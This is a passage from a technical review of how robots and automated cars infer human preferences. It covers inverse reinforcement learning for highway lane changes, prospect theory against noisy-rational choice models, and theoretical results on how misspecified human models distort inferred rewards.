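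A smaller penalty doesn't make the left-hand lane attractive, though. However small the weight becomes, a value of 0.41 is still penalised more than 0.03, so the simulated driver stays behind the truck. As it gets closer, it has to either slow down or accept a higher value of the collision feature. Slowing to the truck's speed would put it 8 metres per second below its desired speed, a penalty of 64 units under the squared speed feature. With so little weight left on avoiding collisions, it may keep its speed and hit the truck.

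Siebinga and colleagues expect that the same flawed feature would cause smaller errors, such as changing lanes too early or too late, if the weights were picked by hand. Learning the weights made these errors worse because it used the collision weight to compensate for the feature's shape.

This account explains the crashes well, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The researchers didn't report how many of the 875 collisions happened this way. They also didn't refit the model with a better collision feature, which would have been the most direct test.

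### Manoeuvres that no weights can produce

In Germany, drivers must use the right-hand lane when it is free, so most lane changes to the right happen because there is room. None of the four features reflects this rule. Siebinga and colleagues therefore left these lane changes out of the test, so their figures cover only manoeuvres that the model had some chance of explaining.

Overtaking causes a different problem. A driver may squeeze into a slow, crowded left-hand lane to pass a truck farther ahead on the right. The move immediately slows her down and brings her closer to other cars, while the benefit comes many seconds later. The simulated drivers looked only 0.2 seconds ahead, during which a car at the average speed in the recordings travels six metres. No setting of the weights can make them account for a benefit beyond that horizon.

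Part of this problem comes from the replication. The researchers kept the original five planning steps but set the length of each step by the frame rate of the recordings. Each step in the original simulator lasted 0.1 seconds, so the original driver model planned half a second ahead. That is still far too short for overtaking, and Sadigh wrote that using the method on the road would require a longer planning horizon. Kim and colleagues considered horizons of 2.4 to 4.8 seconds when they modelled 47 people in the highway game, at least 12 times as long as in the replication.

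The short horizon may also have contributed to the crashes. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the gap to the truck shrinks by only 1.6 metres in 0.2 seconds, so the simulated driver's plan doesn't include the impact until the vehicles are almost touching. Until then, only the collision feature can give the driver a reason to brake, and a low weight removes most of that reason. Siebinga and colleagues didn't vary the horizon, so their study can't show how many crashes a longer one would have prevented.

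### How much the crash rate means

The crash rate also depends on how the researchers ran the simulation. The vehicles around the simulated driver followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to it. If the human had left the lane but the simulated driver stayed in it, a car behind might have hit the simulated driver, where a real driver would have braked. The simulated drivers could also accelerate at up to 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity and far beyond what an ordinary car can reach.

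More importantly, each simulated driver drove through a whole recording without correction. A controller in an automated car would measure the real driver's position many times a second and start a new prediction from there, so small errors would have less time to build up than they did over 14 seconds. A collision in 27% of the simulations therefore doesn't mean that 27% of such a controller's short predictions would contain a collision.

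Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted each set of weights to a single lane change. Several recordings per driver might have given steadier weights, but they expect only a slight improvement because they found that the features were at fault. They also suggest allowing for randomness in people's choices, which their simulated drivers lacked. They tested only one model, so a reward with different features would need its own validation even if its weights also came from IRL.

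The largest gap is that the researchers didn't connect the model to a controller. Some wrong predictions may do no harm because the automated car would have kept its distance anyway, and the researchers say they can't tell which errors matter. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* measured one kind of practical effect by using driver models to control the surrounding traffic on a simulated three-lane highway, training an automated driver among them, and then evaluating its performance. A similar experiment could show how much harm a badly shaped collision feature does, although simulating traffic is a different task from making predictions for a planner.

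### Measuring time instead of distance

Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing the distance-based collision feature with one based on time to collision. In the truck example, this would reverse the ranking of the two lanes, so the driver's move would count as evidence that she wants to avoid collisions.

Research on pedestrians offers some support. Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, gave their model both kinds of feature, so that the fitting could divide the weight between them. One was a bell curve of the distance between two people. The other was a smoothed version of

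E = exp(−τ/3) / τ²

where τ is the time in seconds until they would collide at their current velocities. E is zero when they aren't on a collision course. When they are, it is about 17 times as large at two seconds as at five, so it stays small until a collision is close and then rises steeply.

Gonon and Billard fitted two versions of the model, which differed in how they penalised acceleration, to 22 scenes from a shopping mall. They used Levine and Koltun's approximation, which had failed on so many lane changes. With the features on a common scale, the time-based feature had about 20 times the weight of the distance-based one in the first version and seven times in the second. They then used both versions to predict 99 scenes from a university campus, in which the recorded paths contained two collisions by their measure. The first version produced four collisions and the second produced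 none, compared with 38 for a model in which everyone walked at a constant velocity.

The weights suggest that time to collision explains people's movements better than distance does, at least on foot. But the weights depended on how the researchers prepared the data. When the researchers smoothed the recorded paths too little, the time-based feature received almost no weight. The collision counts are harder to interpret, because Gonon and Billard didn't compare their model with a version without the time-based feature.

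Siebinga and colleagues point to a driving model by Huang, Wu and Lv that uses speed-based features for risk. In an earlier paper, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers (Huang, Lv and Wu, 2020) also changed the fitting method by generating a range of feasible paths as smooth curves and comparing the recorded path with those. The learner can then compare what the driver did with clearly different manoeuvres, rather than only small departures from it, but not with paths that the generator doesn't produce.

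### Driver types, social terms and learned features

Drivers also differ, so Sadigh's thesis models attentive and distracted drivers separately, giving distracted drivers a lower weight on collision avoidance. The automated car starts with a probability for each type and updates both as the person reacts. It can also edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there responds.

The highway study suggests that a learned reward model could mistake an attentive driver for a distracted one. In the truck example, an attentive driver made a safe lane change and ended up with a low collision weight, which is how the thesis represents distraction. Adding more types wouldn't correct this if they all used the same distance-based feature.

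Other researchers have added terms for how drivers treat each other, such as a courtesy term for the inconvenience a driver causes and a weight for how much she values other people's progress. These terms can explain why a driver slows down to let another car in, which delays her and looks like a mistake under a purely selfish reward. They address a different omission from the one that caused the crashes, so a model might need both kinds of change.

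Another approach avoids choosing the features by hand. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses adversarial IRL, in which one program drives and a second learns to distinguish its driving from recordings of real traffic. The second program's score serves as the reward, so the first improves by becoming harder to distinguish from a human driver.

The form of the reward can still cause problems. The second program usually recognises simulated driving, so the reward is negative on average, and a simulated driver that loses points at every step can do best by ending the drive early. The 2025 work addresses this by adding a constant to the reward. This would make no difference if every drive lasted equally long, but because drives can end early, it makes staying on the road worthwhile.

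Learned driving rewards may also not transfer to different road layouts or traffic densities, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review that covers both ordinary and adversarial IRL. Transfer was one of the main reasons for learning rewards. But when a feature is badly shaped, its weight absorbs the errors, so the weight depends on the traffic in the recordings as well as on the driver's preferences. On a road with larger gaps between cars, the same driver could appear to care much more about avoiding a collision.

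## Choices under risk that noisy rationality cannot reproduce

A robot can know exactly what a person is trying to achieve and still mispredict her choice. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, had people work with a robot arm to build a tower from five cups. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one took less work and earned 105 points if it stood, but 80% of the time it collapsed and earned nothing. The unstable tower was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower. The researchers encouraged ten participants in their lab to earn as many points as they could, but the participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

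The highway driver model failed largely because its reward had the wrong parts. In the tower task, the researchers set the reward themselves, but the noisy-rational model still can't reproduce what people did.

### Why no β fits the towers

If the value of each tower is its expected number of points, the noisy-rational formula gives

P(stable) = exp(20β) / (exp(20β) + exp(21β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β))

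The last step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(20β). At β = 0, exp(β) is 1 and the probability is one half. Any positive β makes exp(β) larger than 1, which pushes the probability below one half. The closest the model can get to 75% is therefore 50%, and only when β = 0, where both options are equally likely.

The same holds for any set of options. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions is exp(β × the difference in their values), so no value of β can make a suboptimal action the most likely one, as the Stanford AI Lab notes in its account of the work. A robot that estimated β from the tower choices would get a value near zero and treat people as choosing at random, although three-quarters of the choices were the same.

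A β of about −1.1 would produce the 75%, but it would describe someone who prefers worse options in general, which people don't. In a driving survey by Kwon and colleagues, participants chose the better option in 93% of trials when the expected rewards were far apart.

A more promising fix is to let the reward differ from the points. Perhaps 105 points feel less than five times as good as 20, in which case the stable tower is the better choice for most people and the formula works again. Economists call this expected utility. A person assigns her own value to each outcome, then averages those values, weighted by the true probabilities. This would explain the choice of tower, but Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, report choices that no such reward can explain. They offered 156 money managers two pairs of bets on how much the Dow Jones index would change by the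 next day's close.

| | Change below 30 | Change of 30 to 35 | Change above 35 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, bet A | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| First pair, bet B | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Second pair, bet A | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Second pair, bet B | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

The two pairs differ only in the first column, where A and B always pay the same. That column adds the same value to both bets, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The noisy-rational formula depends only on this difference, so it gives A the same probability in both pairs, for any reward and any β. But the share of managers who chose A fell from 68% to 23%. Differences between the managers can't explain the drop either, as long as each manager judged the index in the same way both times. Managers seem to have valued the certainty of A in the first pair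 for its own sake.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is cumulative prospect theory, which changes both the values and the probabilities in the average. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now. The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^ρ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for losses

The exponent ρ is usually below 1, so the difference between 10 and 20 points feels larger than the difference between 110 and 120. The number λ measures loss aversion. When it is 2, losing something hurts twice as much as gaining it pleases. (Kwon and colleagues use separate exponents for gains and losses and call them α and β, but their β has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient.)

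A second function turns each probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is smaller, rare outcomes count for more than their probability and common ones for less. When a gamble has several possible gains, the theory ranks them from best to worst and applies w to the probability of gaining at least each amount. Each outcome's weight is the increase in w when its probability is added to that of the better outcomes, which is why the theory is called cumulative. An older version weighted every probability separately and could assign a higher value to a gamble that was plainly worse than another.

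Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median ρ was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of 11%, and a 95% chance gets 85%. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202.

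These biases can favour risk as well as caution. Of the 25 students, 22 avoided risk when a gain was likely but sought it when a gain was rare, as people do when they buy lottery tickets. With losses they did the opposite, avoiding small chances of a loss and gambling to escape a likely one. A robot that assumed people were always cautious would get two of these four cases wrong.

Kwon and colleagues predict a person's actions by putting the resulting value, instead of the expected reward, into the usual exponential formula. Their model, which they call risk-aware, has six parameters, whereas the noisy-rational model has only β.

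### Working through the towers

The table below applies the theory to the two towers as an illustration. It uses the students' median values, not numbers fitted to the tower builders.

| Assumptions | Stable tower | Unstable tower |
|---|---|---|
| Expected points | 20 | 21 |
| ρ = 0.88, true probabilities | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| ρ = 0.88, γ = 0.61 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| As above, with 20 points as the reference point | 0 | −8.0 |

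In the second row, the exponent shrinks the value of 105 points by a larger proportion than that of 20 points, so the stable tower comes out ahead. A β of about 0.56 would then give it 75% of the choices. In the third row, probability weighting makes the 20% chance of success count as 26%, and the unstable tower comes out ahead again. With the standard parameters, then, the theory fails to predict the majority's choice. It can still fit that choice, for instance with a ρ below about 0.81, but this means choosing the parameters to suit the result. Tversky and Kahneman's data suggest why the towers are so close in value. Their median student valued a 25% chance of $100 at exactly $25, so the effects of the exponent and probability weighting roughly cancel out around this probability.

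The last row applies if the builder thinks of the 20 points as already hers. A collapse then counts as a loss of 20, and loss aversion (with λ = 2.25 and γ = 0.69 for losses) makes the unstable tower look very bad. People may well have seen the task this way, but Kwon and colleagues' formulas measure gains and losses from zero. Tversky and Kahneman say there is no formal theory of how people frame a choice, so a robot would have to guess the reference point.

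Participants may also have slightly misjudged the probability. The unstable tower is the better choice only if it stands more than 20/105, or 19%, of the time. Nobody told the participants that the true figure was 20%. The lab group learned it by building towers, and someone who tried the unstable tower five times had a one in three chance of never seeing it stand. If she concluded that it worked 15% of the time, it would be worth 15.75 points to her. The ordinary noisy-rational model would then predict that she would build the stable one, without any distortion of values or probabilities.

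### Fitting the model to people's choices

Kwon and colleagues first surveyed 30 people recruited online. Participants imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they sped up and the light turned red, they would pay a $500 ticket, and if they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%) and gave people either eight seconds or unlimited time to decide. Some questions gave no information about the odds, some stated the percentage, and some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars.

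In every version, most people stopped, which was the better choice when the light turned red 95% of the time but not when it turned red 5% of the time. The researchers fitted the risk-aware and noisy-rational models to these choices and measured the gap between predicted and actual shares with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. They reported its logarithm, so a more negative score is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. The difference came from the 5% condition, and at 95% the two models did about equally well.

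Prospect theory fits this case more naturally than it fits the towers. A 5% chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average, but with the students' median values a driver would pay up to about $41 to avoid it. She would stop even if the late fine were between $25 and $41, when speeding up would cost less on average. The fitted model likewise suggested that people overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. But some participants may have stopped because running a red light is dangerous and illegal, which the fines don't account for. In that case the robot's model would be missing a feature, and the effect of that feature would have appeared in the fitted model as a mistake about probability.

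In the second test, an online version of the tower task, 50 people watched ten videos of people building towers with the robot. All five stable towers stood, but only one of the five unstable towers did. Participants again preferred the stable tower, and the Stanford AI Lab puts the share at 84% in its preliminary studies. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the noisy-rational model −1.3.

If 84% is the right share for this group, a coin toss would score about −1.4, so the noisy-rational model had learned essentially nothing from the data, as the proof implies. A score of −8.7 would then mean missing the true share by less than one percentage point. However, the researchers fitted and scored the models on the same choices, and a model with several adjustable numbers should be able to match a single percentage almost perfectly.

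In a follow-up simulation, Kwon and colleagues kept the chance of a red light at 95% and invented groups of drivers who ran the light anyway. The risk-aware model was flexible enough to match these reckless drivers too. This is useful if such drivers exist, but it also means that a good fit doesn't show that the theory describes how people think. The reported significance levels add little support. The test for the 50 online participants has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 sets of parameters the researchers drew when fitting each model, so it seems to measure how consistent the fitting was, not how well the result would hold for other people.

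The appendix contains a better test, because it uses one set of choices to predict another. Seventeen people each played two maze games in which they collected rewards on the way to a goal. Each maze had two versions. Players could see the rewards in both, and knew they had a 95% chance of being in the first and a 5% chance of being in the second. They had two minutes per game, too little time to work out the best route exactly. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each player's moves in one game and used them to predict the player's moves in the other. The risk-aware model assigned significantly higher probability to the routes players took in the other game.

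Players' choices in the test maze also matched both of prospect theory's predictions about rare outcomes. Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. Yet 15 of the 17 accepted about 0.9 to avoid a route that offered 1.6 with a 5% risk of losing 10, even though the risky route was worth slightly more on average. This pattern is stronger evidence than the fit to a single percentage, but the group was small and both games involved the same 5% chance.

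### When the robot acts on the prediction

The ten people in the lab built towers with a robot arm that used one of the two models to predict which cup they would take. Each person practised five times with each version of the robot, then built one final tower with each. When the robot used the noisy-rational model, it predicted that people would build the unstable tower and reached for a cup accordingly. People usually wanted the stable tower, so they and the robot often got in each other's way, and the robot had to plan a new movement. One participant complained that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

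With the risk-aware model, teams finished significantly faster (t(9) = 2.89) and the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24). Participants also felt that they had worked more efficiently, but their preference for this version of the robot fell just short of statistical significance.

Kwon and colleagues treat the shorter path as a sign of safety, because the arm travelled farther when it had to replan around a person. Path length is a reasonable measure of interference but a weak measure of danger, since a long detour may keep the arm much farther from someone's hand than a short path would.

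The study also doesn't show that prospect theory was necessary. A robot that counted earlier choices could have predicted that most people would build the stable tower, and reached for the same cups. The noisy-rational robot might also have done better with a different planner. Since its model assigns the towers nearly equal probabilities at a low β, it could have waited to see which cup the person reached for. Prospect theory should have an advantage when the points or probabilities change and old counts no longer apply, but the lab study didn't change them.

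Kwon and colleagues' model has limits, some of which they acknowledge. Its extra parameters can overfit when data are scarce, and the robot needs to know the probabilities and rewards a person faces. Apart from the mazes, every test involved a single decision. The yellow-light study recorded only what people said they would do, with no real car, passengers or money involved.

### Risk-aware models in traffic and physical contact

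Recordings of real driving avoid the problem of stated choices. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) used a model based on prospect theory to predict how drivers merge at a roundabout. The model predicted merges better than a fixed rule based on time to collision and about as well as a neural network that needed much more training data. But they didn't compare it with a noisy-rational model, so the result doesn't show how much prospect theory's distortions of value and probability contributed.

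According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, the parameters of prospect theory are hard to estimate from driving data, and the models are mostly limited to single decisions and don't represent how a choice develops over time. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) had already extended the theory to interactions with many steps. It estimates people's rewards, their risk parameters and how many steps ahead they reason about each other, all from the same demonstrations. This removes the limit to single decisions but makes estimation harder, because more combinations of parameters can explain the same behaviour.

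In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten people held the handle of a robot that would either help them reach a target or push them sideways. A screen showed the chance of a push, from 10% to 90%, and people decided whether to brace beforehand. Five braced almost regardless of the odds, and the other five braced more often as a push became more likely. One person who always braced explained, "I trust myself more than the robot". Average risk parameters would have fit neither group well.

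Prospect theory matched these choices about as closely as logistic regression, a two-parameter statistical curve that makes no psychological assumptions. The fitted weighting parameters also changed considerably when Lin and colleagues started the fit from different values. In the group that responded to the odds, people typically braced less than 10% of the time when the chance of a push was 10%, and more than half of them braced over 90% of the time when it was 90%. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a distorted sense of probability, but people who judged the odds correctly could do the same, because bracing is rarely worth the effort at 10% and nearly always worth it at 90%.

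Risk attitudes can also depend on the situation. Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, asked people to choose paths through a virtual grocery shop during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants' descriptions of their own attitude to risk and urgency didn't correlate with the paths they chose, so a robot couldn't have set its parameters by asking them. According to UC San Diego's *How risk averse are humans when interacting with robots*, people focused on the certain reward for finishing quickly and gave less thought to the possible infection. The cup stackers also favoured a certain reward, but theirs came from the safe option.

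The robot itself may change how much risk people take. In *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams*, participants inflated a virtual balloon in a game while collaborating or competing with a small humanoid robot, and social interaction with the robot increased their risk-taking. Parameters that a robot learns from people working alone might therefore be wrong once it joins them.

### Getting the risk attitude wrong

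A risk-aware robot can estimate each partner's attitude to risk from her behaviour and adapt to it. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, found that simulated agents with this ability coordinated better with biased partners than agents that assumed their partners were rational. The partners were also simulated, and their biases came from prospect theory, the same theory the agents used to model them.

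In an experiment published in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Smith and Zhang tested what happens when a robot misjudges a person's attitude to risk. Thirty-eight people each played seven games in which they and a robot pursued a target together and could take risky shortcuts. To make people cautious or bold, the researchers told them to expect either a high chance of a large penalty or a low chance of a small one. The robot's model assumed either the matching attitude or the opposite one. When it assumed the opposite attitude, teams earned less and completed fewer tasks, and people trusted the robot less as the games went on.

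These results support modelling risk only if the robot can identify a person's attitude to it reliably. The experiment compared correct risk models with incorrect ones and had no noisy-rational robot, so it can't show whether a wrong risk model is worse than none. Smith and Zhang also excluded eight people whose behaviour didn't match the intended effect of the instructions. The instructions changed what people believed about the penalties, so the robot may have been wrong about those beliefs rather than about people's attitude to risk.

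Some researchers instead use evidence-accumulation models, which predict when a person will act as well as what she will do. These models assume that she gathers noisy evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Timing matters when a car has to predict whether a driver will brake now or in two seconds. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) combines such a model with a measure of each driver's sensitivity to risk, and reports accurate predictions of emergency manoeuvres in a driving simulator. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of these models in traffic, warns that continuous tasks such as steering raise problems that don't arise in laboratory trials with separate choices.

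A wrong assumption about risk can also affect the reward a robot learns from people's choices. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated users who compared pairs of actions by a robot moving among pedestrians. Each action could lead to 50 different outcomes, some of which included collisions. When the simulated users followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions than one that estimated their risk parameters, even when given more comparisons. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer numbers to estimate. Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler learner had explained the risk-sensitive users' choices by distorting the reward. They haven't yet tested this with people.

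## How errors about human choice distort the inferred reward

To learn a reward from behaviour, a robot needs an assumption about how people act on what they want. If the assumption is wrong, the error can distort the learned reward, as the simulations by Tung and colleagues suggest. No model of human choice is exact, so it matters how wrong one can be before the learned reward becomes misleading. Two research groups have studied this question mathematically, and their answers seem contradictory.

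### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the robot's assumption as a function f. It takes a reward and returns the behaviour that the reward would produce, meaning the probability of every action in every state. The person's real behaviour comes from a different function, g, applied to her true reward R*. With unlimited data, the robot settles on a reward R_H that explains what it saw:

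f(R_H) = g(R*)

The assumption is robust if every R_H that solves this equation is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. In Skalse and Abate's weak sense of "equivalent", the two rewards make the same behaviour optimal. In their strong sense, the two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

For the noisy-rational model, one of their theorems says exactly when the weak guarantee holds. The person must take every action at least occasionally, and in every state s and for every reward she might have,

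argmaxₐ P(a | s) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a)

Here P(a | s) is how often she takes action a in state s, Q*(s, a) is the action's true value if she acts perfectly afterwards, and argmaxₐ picks out the action with the highest number. The condition requires only that the action she takes most often is the best one.

Suppose the walker heading for the door goes straight 60% of the time, turns back 25% and veers 15%, although veering is much better for her than turning back. A robot that assumes the noisy-rational model with β = 1 infers that veering is 1.39 points worse than going straight and turning back only 0.88 points worse. It correctly ranks going straight first but wrongly ranks turning back above veering. If something blocked the straight route, a robot trying to guide her to the door would turn her back.

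| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best actions right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and even a correct model gives no guarantee |
| Noisy-rational | Any, as long as the best action is the most frequent | A wrong β only |
| Maximum-entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The optimal model assumes that every recorded action is perfect, so a single mistake can distort the reward it infers. The maximum-entropy model assumes that people try both to collect reward and to keep their choices random, with a weight that sets how much the randomness counts. The noisy-rational model makes the weakest assumption of the three, that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The cup-stackers violated even this assumption, because they usually chose the tower with the lower expected score.

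To use any of the three models, the robot must also know how much the person discounts future rewards and how her actions affect the world. If it is wrong about either, even the weak guarantee no longer holds. This is a problem because designers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. To apply their reasoning to a simple choice, suppose someone can walk straight to her desk or stop at the coffee machine on the way, and a reward one step later is worth 80% as much to her as an immediate one. If we add 80 points to her reward for walking to the machine and subtract 100 for walking on from it, the loss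 comes one step later and counts as 80, so the two changes cancel out and she behaves exactly as before.

A robot that assumes a rate of 90% counts the loss as 90, so the same change makes the coffee stop 10 points worse in its calculation. Reversing the signs makes the stop 10 points better. Her behaviour is identical under all these rewards, so the robot can't tell which one she has, yet they lead it to opposite decisions about the coffee machine. The added amounts can be arbitrarily large, so they can outweigh everything else in the reward even when the two rates are 80% and 80.1%.

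Errors about the effects of actions distort the inferred reward in a similar way. On a slippery floor, for example, someone who steps right might be equally likely to move right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward gives a point for each movement. Another takes away a point for moving right and gives two for each diagonal. Both average one point for a step right on the slippery floor, so they produce the same behaviour there, but on a dry floor they lead to movement in opposite directions. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these results should hold for most models of behaviour.

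Skalse and Abate measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove from each reward everything that can't affect how it ranks behaviour, scale both to the same size, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank behaviour identically and 1 if their rankings are opposite. A reward that ranks all behaviour equally is at distance 0.5 from any reward that doesn't. If the assumed discount rate or dynamics are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

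Small errors in the behaviour itself can be worse. With β = 1, someone who prefers the left of two corridors by 0.01 points takes it 50.25% of the time. If she preferred the right one by the same amount, she would take the left 49.75% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that this weakness affects any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the noisy-rational and maximum-entropy models. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because a reward can contain large amounts that cancel out, like the points at the coffee machine, and so hardly affect behaviour.

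These are worst cases, and the distance makes some of them look more serious than they are. It scales every reward to the same size, so a mistake about something she barely cares about counts as the largest possible error. She would lose only 0.01 points by taking the wrong corridor, and a robot that only had to predict her route would lose almost nothing. The coffee machine example is more serious, but it arises only if the hypothesis space allows large opposing rewards for individual steps. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards might rule out such cases, provided the true reward stays inside the restricted set.

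### When a better model guarantees a better reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, for any set of recorded continuous actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the robot's model of human behaviour predicts and still have a very different reward from the one the robot infers.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ describes which end she prefers. The robot sees her pick 1 and infers that she likes high numbers. But suppose people who like low numbers are a billion times more likely than the robot's model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they still rarely pick a number there, so the model is almost right about their behaviour overall. Yet the one recorded choice falls inside the interval, so the robot's estimate of θ is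 almost as wrong as possible.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly on the recorded actions. Under two assumptions, they prove a reassuring result:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)]

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred weights θ̃ and the true weights θ*. The right side depends on the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the robot's model of it, averaged over the states she visits. If this divergence is zero, the inferred weights are correct. The bound on the squared distance is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the distance itself requires a fourfold reduction in the divergence.

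The first assumption is that the data determine a single set of weights. The second, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. An action that becomes less likely as a weight rises can then never become more likely again as the weight rises further. Under the robot's model, the inferred weights fit the data better than the true ones do, but by no more than the model's misfit at the true weights, which is the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, weights far from the best fit must fit much worse, so the true weights can't be far from the inferred ones.

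The second assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They also derive limits on the divergence for particular mistakes, such as a wrong discount rate, but these are so loose that the case for optimism rests mainly on the experiments. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is about 500, whereas a model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

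### The gridworld and Lunar Lander tests

In the first experiments, a simulated person crossed one of three small grids. A distant goal was worth 3 points and a nearby waypoint 1, and lava trapped anyone who stepped into it. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Hong and colleagues gave the simulated person one of two biases, either underestimating how often moves went astray or undervaluing later rewards. The robot assumed the person was noisily rational and estimated how much the goal was worth. Small divergences between the person and the model led to small errors in this estimate.

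The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's location from the flight path. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the group and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They started with a model of a near-perfect pilot and gradually mixed in the imitation. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model became more human, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a very large error in the inferred reward.

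These tests were easier than most real problems. Each had only one unknown number, so the robot couldn't confuse one weight with another. In the test with people, every change also moved the model directly towards the right answer. Researchers who improve a model usually correct one bias and leave others in place, which might not improve the inferred reward as steadily.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew a simulated person's bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality. In random decision problems and a driving task, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. For example, someone who can look only four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because she can't see the bigger one farther away. The learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the bigger one.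 This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because ignoring such short-sightedness isn't a small error in the model of the person.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues, arguing that the data rarely single out one reward, that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds, and that rewards with nearly equal weights can still rank behaviour in opposite ways.

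The theorems are compatible, though, because the assumptions of Hong and colleagues exclude the troublesome cases. At the coffee machine, the reward can change a great deal without affecting behaviour. The probabilities are then flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. In the corridor example, the inferred and true rewards differ by only 0.02 points, which Hong and colleagues count as a small error but Skalse and Abate count as the largest possible one.

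The relevant result depends on the robot's hypothesis space and its task. A model with a few well-chosen features is closer to the conditions in Hong and colleagues' result, especially if the robot only needs to predict people in familiar surroundings. A flexible reward that the robot will use to plan on someone's behalf is closer to the conditions in Skalse and Abate's. Both groups assume that the true reward is among those the robot can consider, so neither result covers the lane-change failures, where the features were wrong.

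### Options the person didn't have

A robot can also be wrong about what a person could have done. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe someone using a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry coffee. She wants the cup upright, but the arm is hard to control, and her best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. Because the arm can carry a cup without spilling, the robot assumes she could have done this and infers that she wanted to spill the coffee.

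Researchers call the options in the denominator of the noisy-rational formula the person's choice set. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two rewards. The correct one subtracts a point for every quarter of the cup spilled, and the other adds a point. With β = 1, the probability the robot assigns to the correct reward depends on the choice set as follows.

| Amounts the robot thinks she could have spilled | After one demonstration | After three |
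|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 12% | 0.2% |
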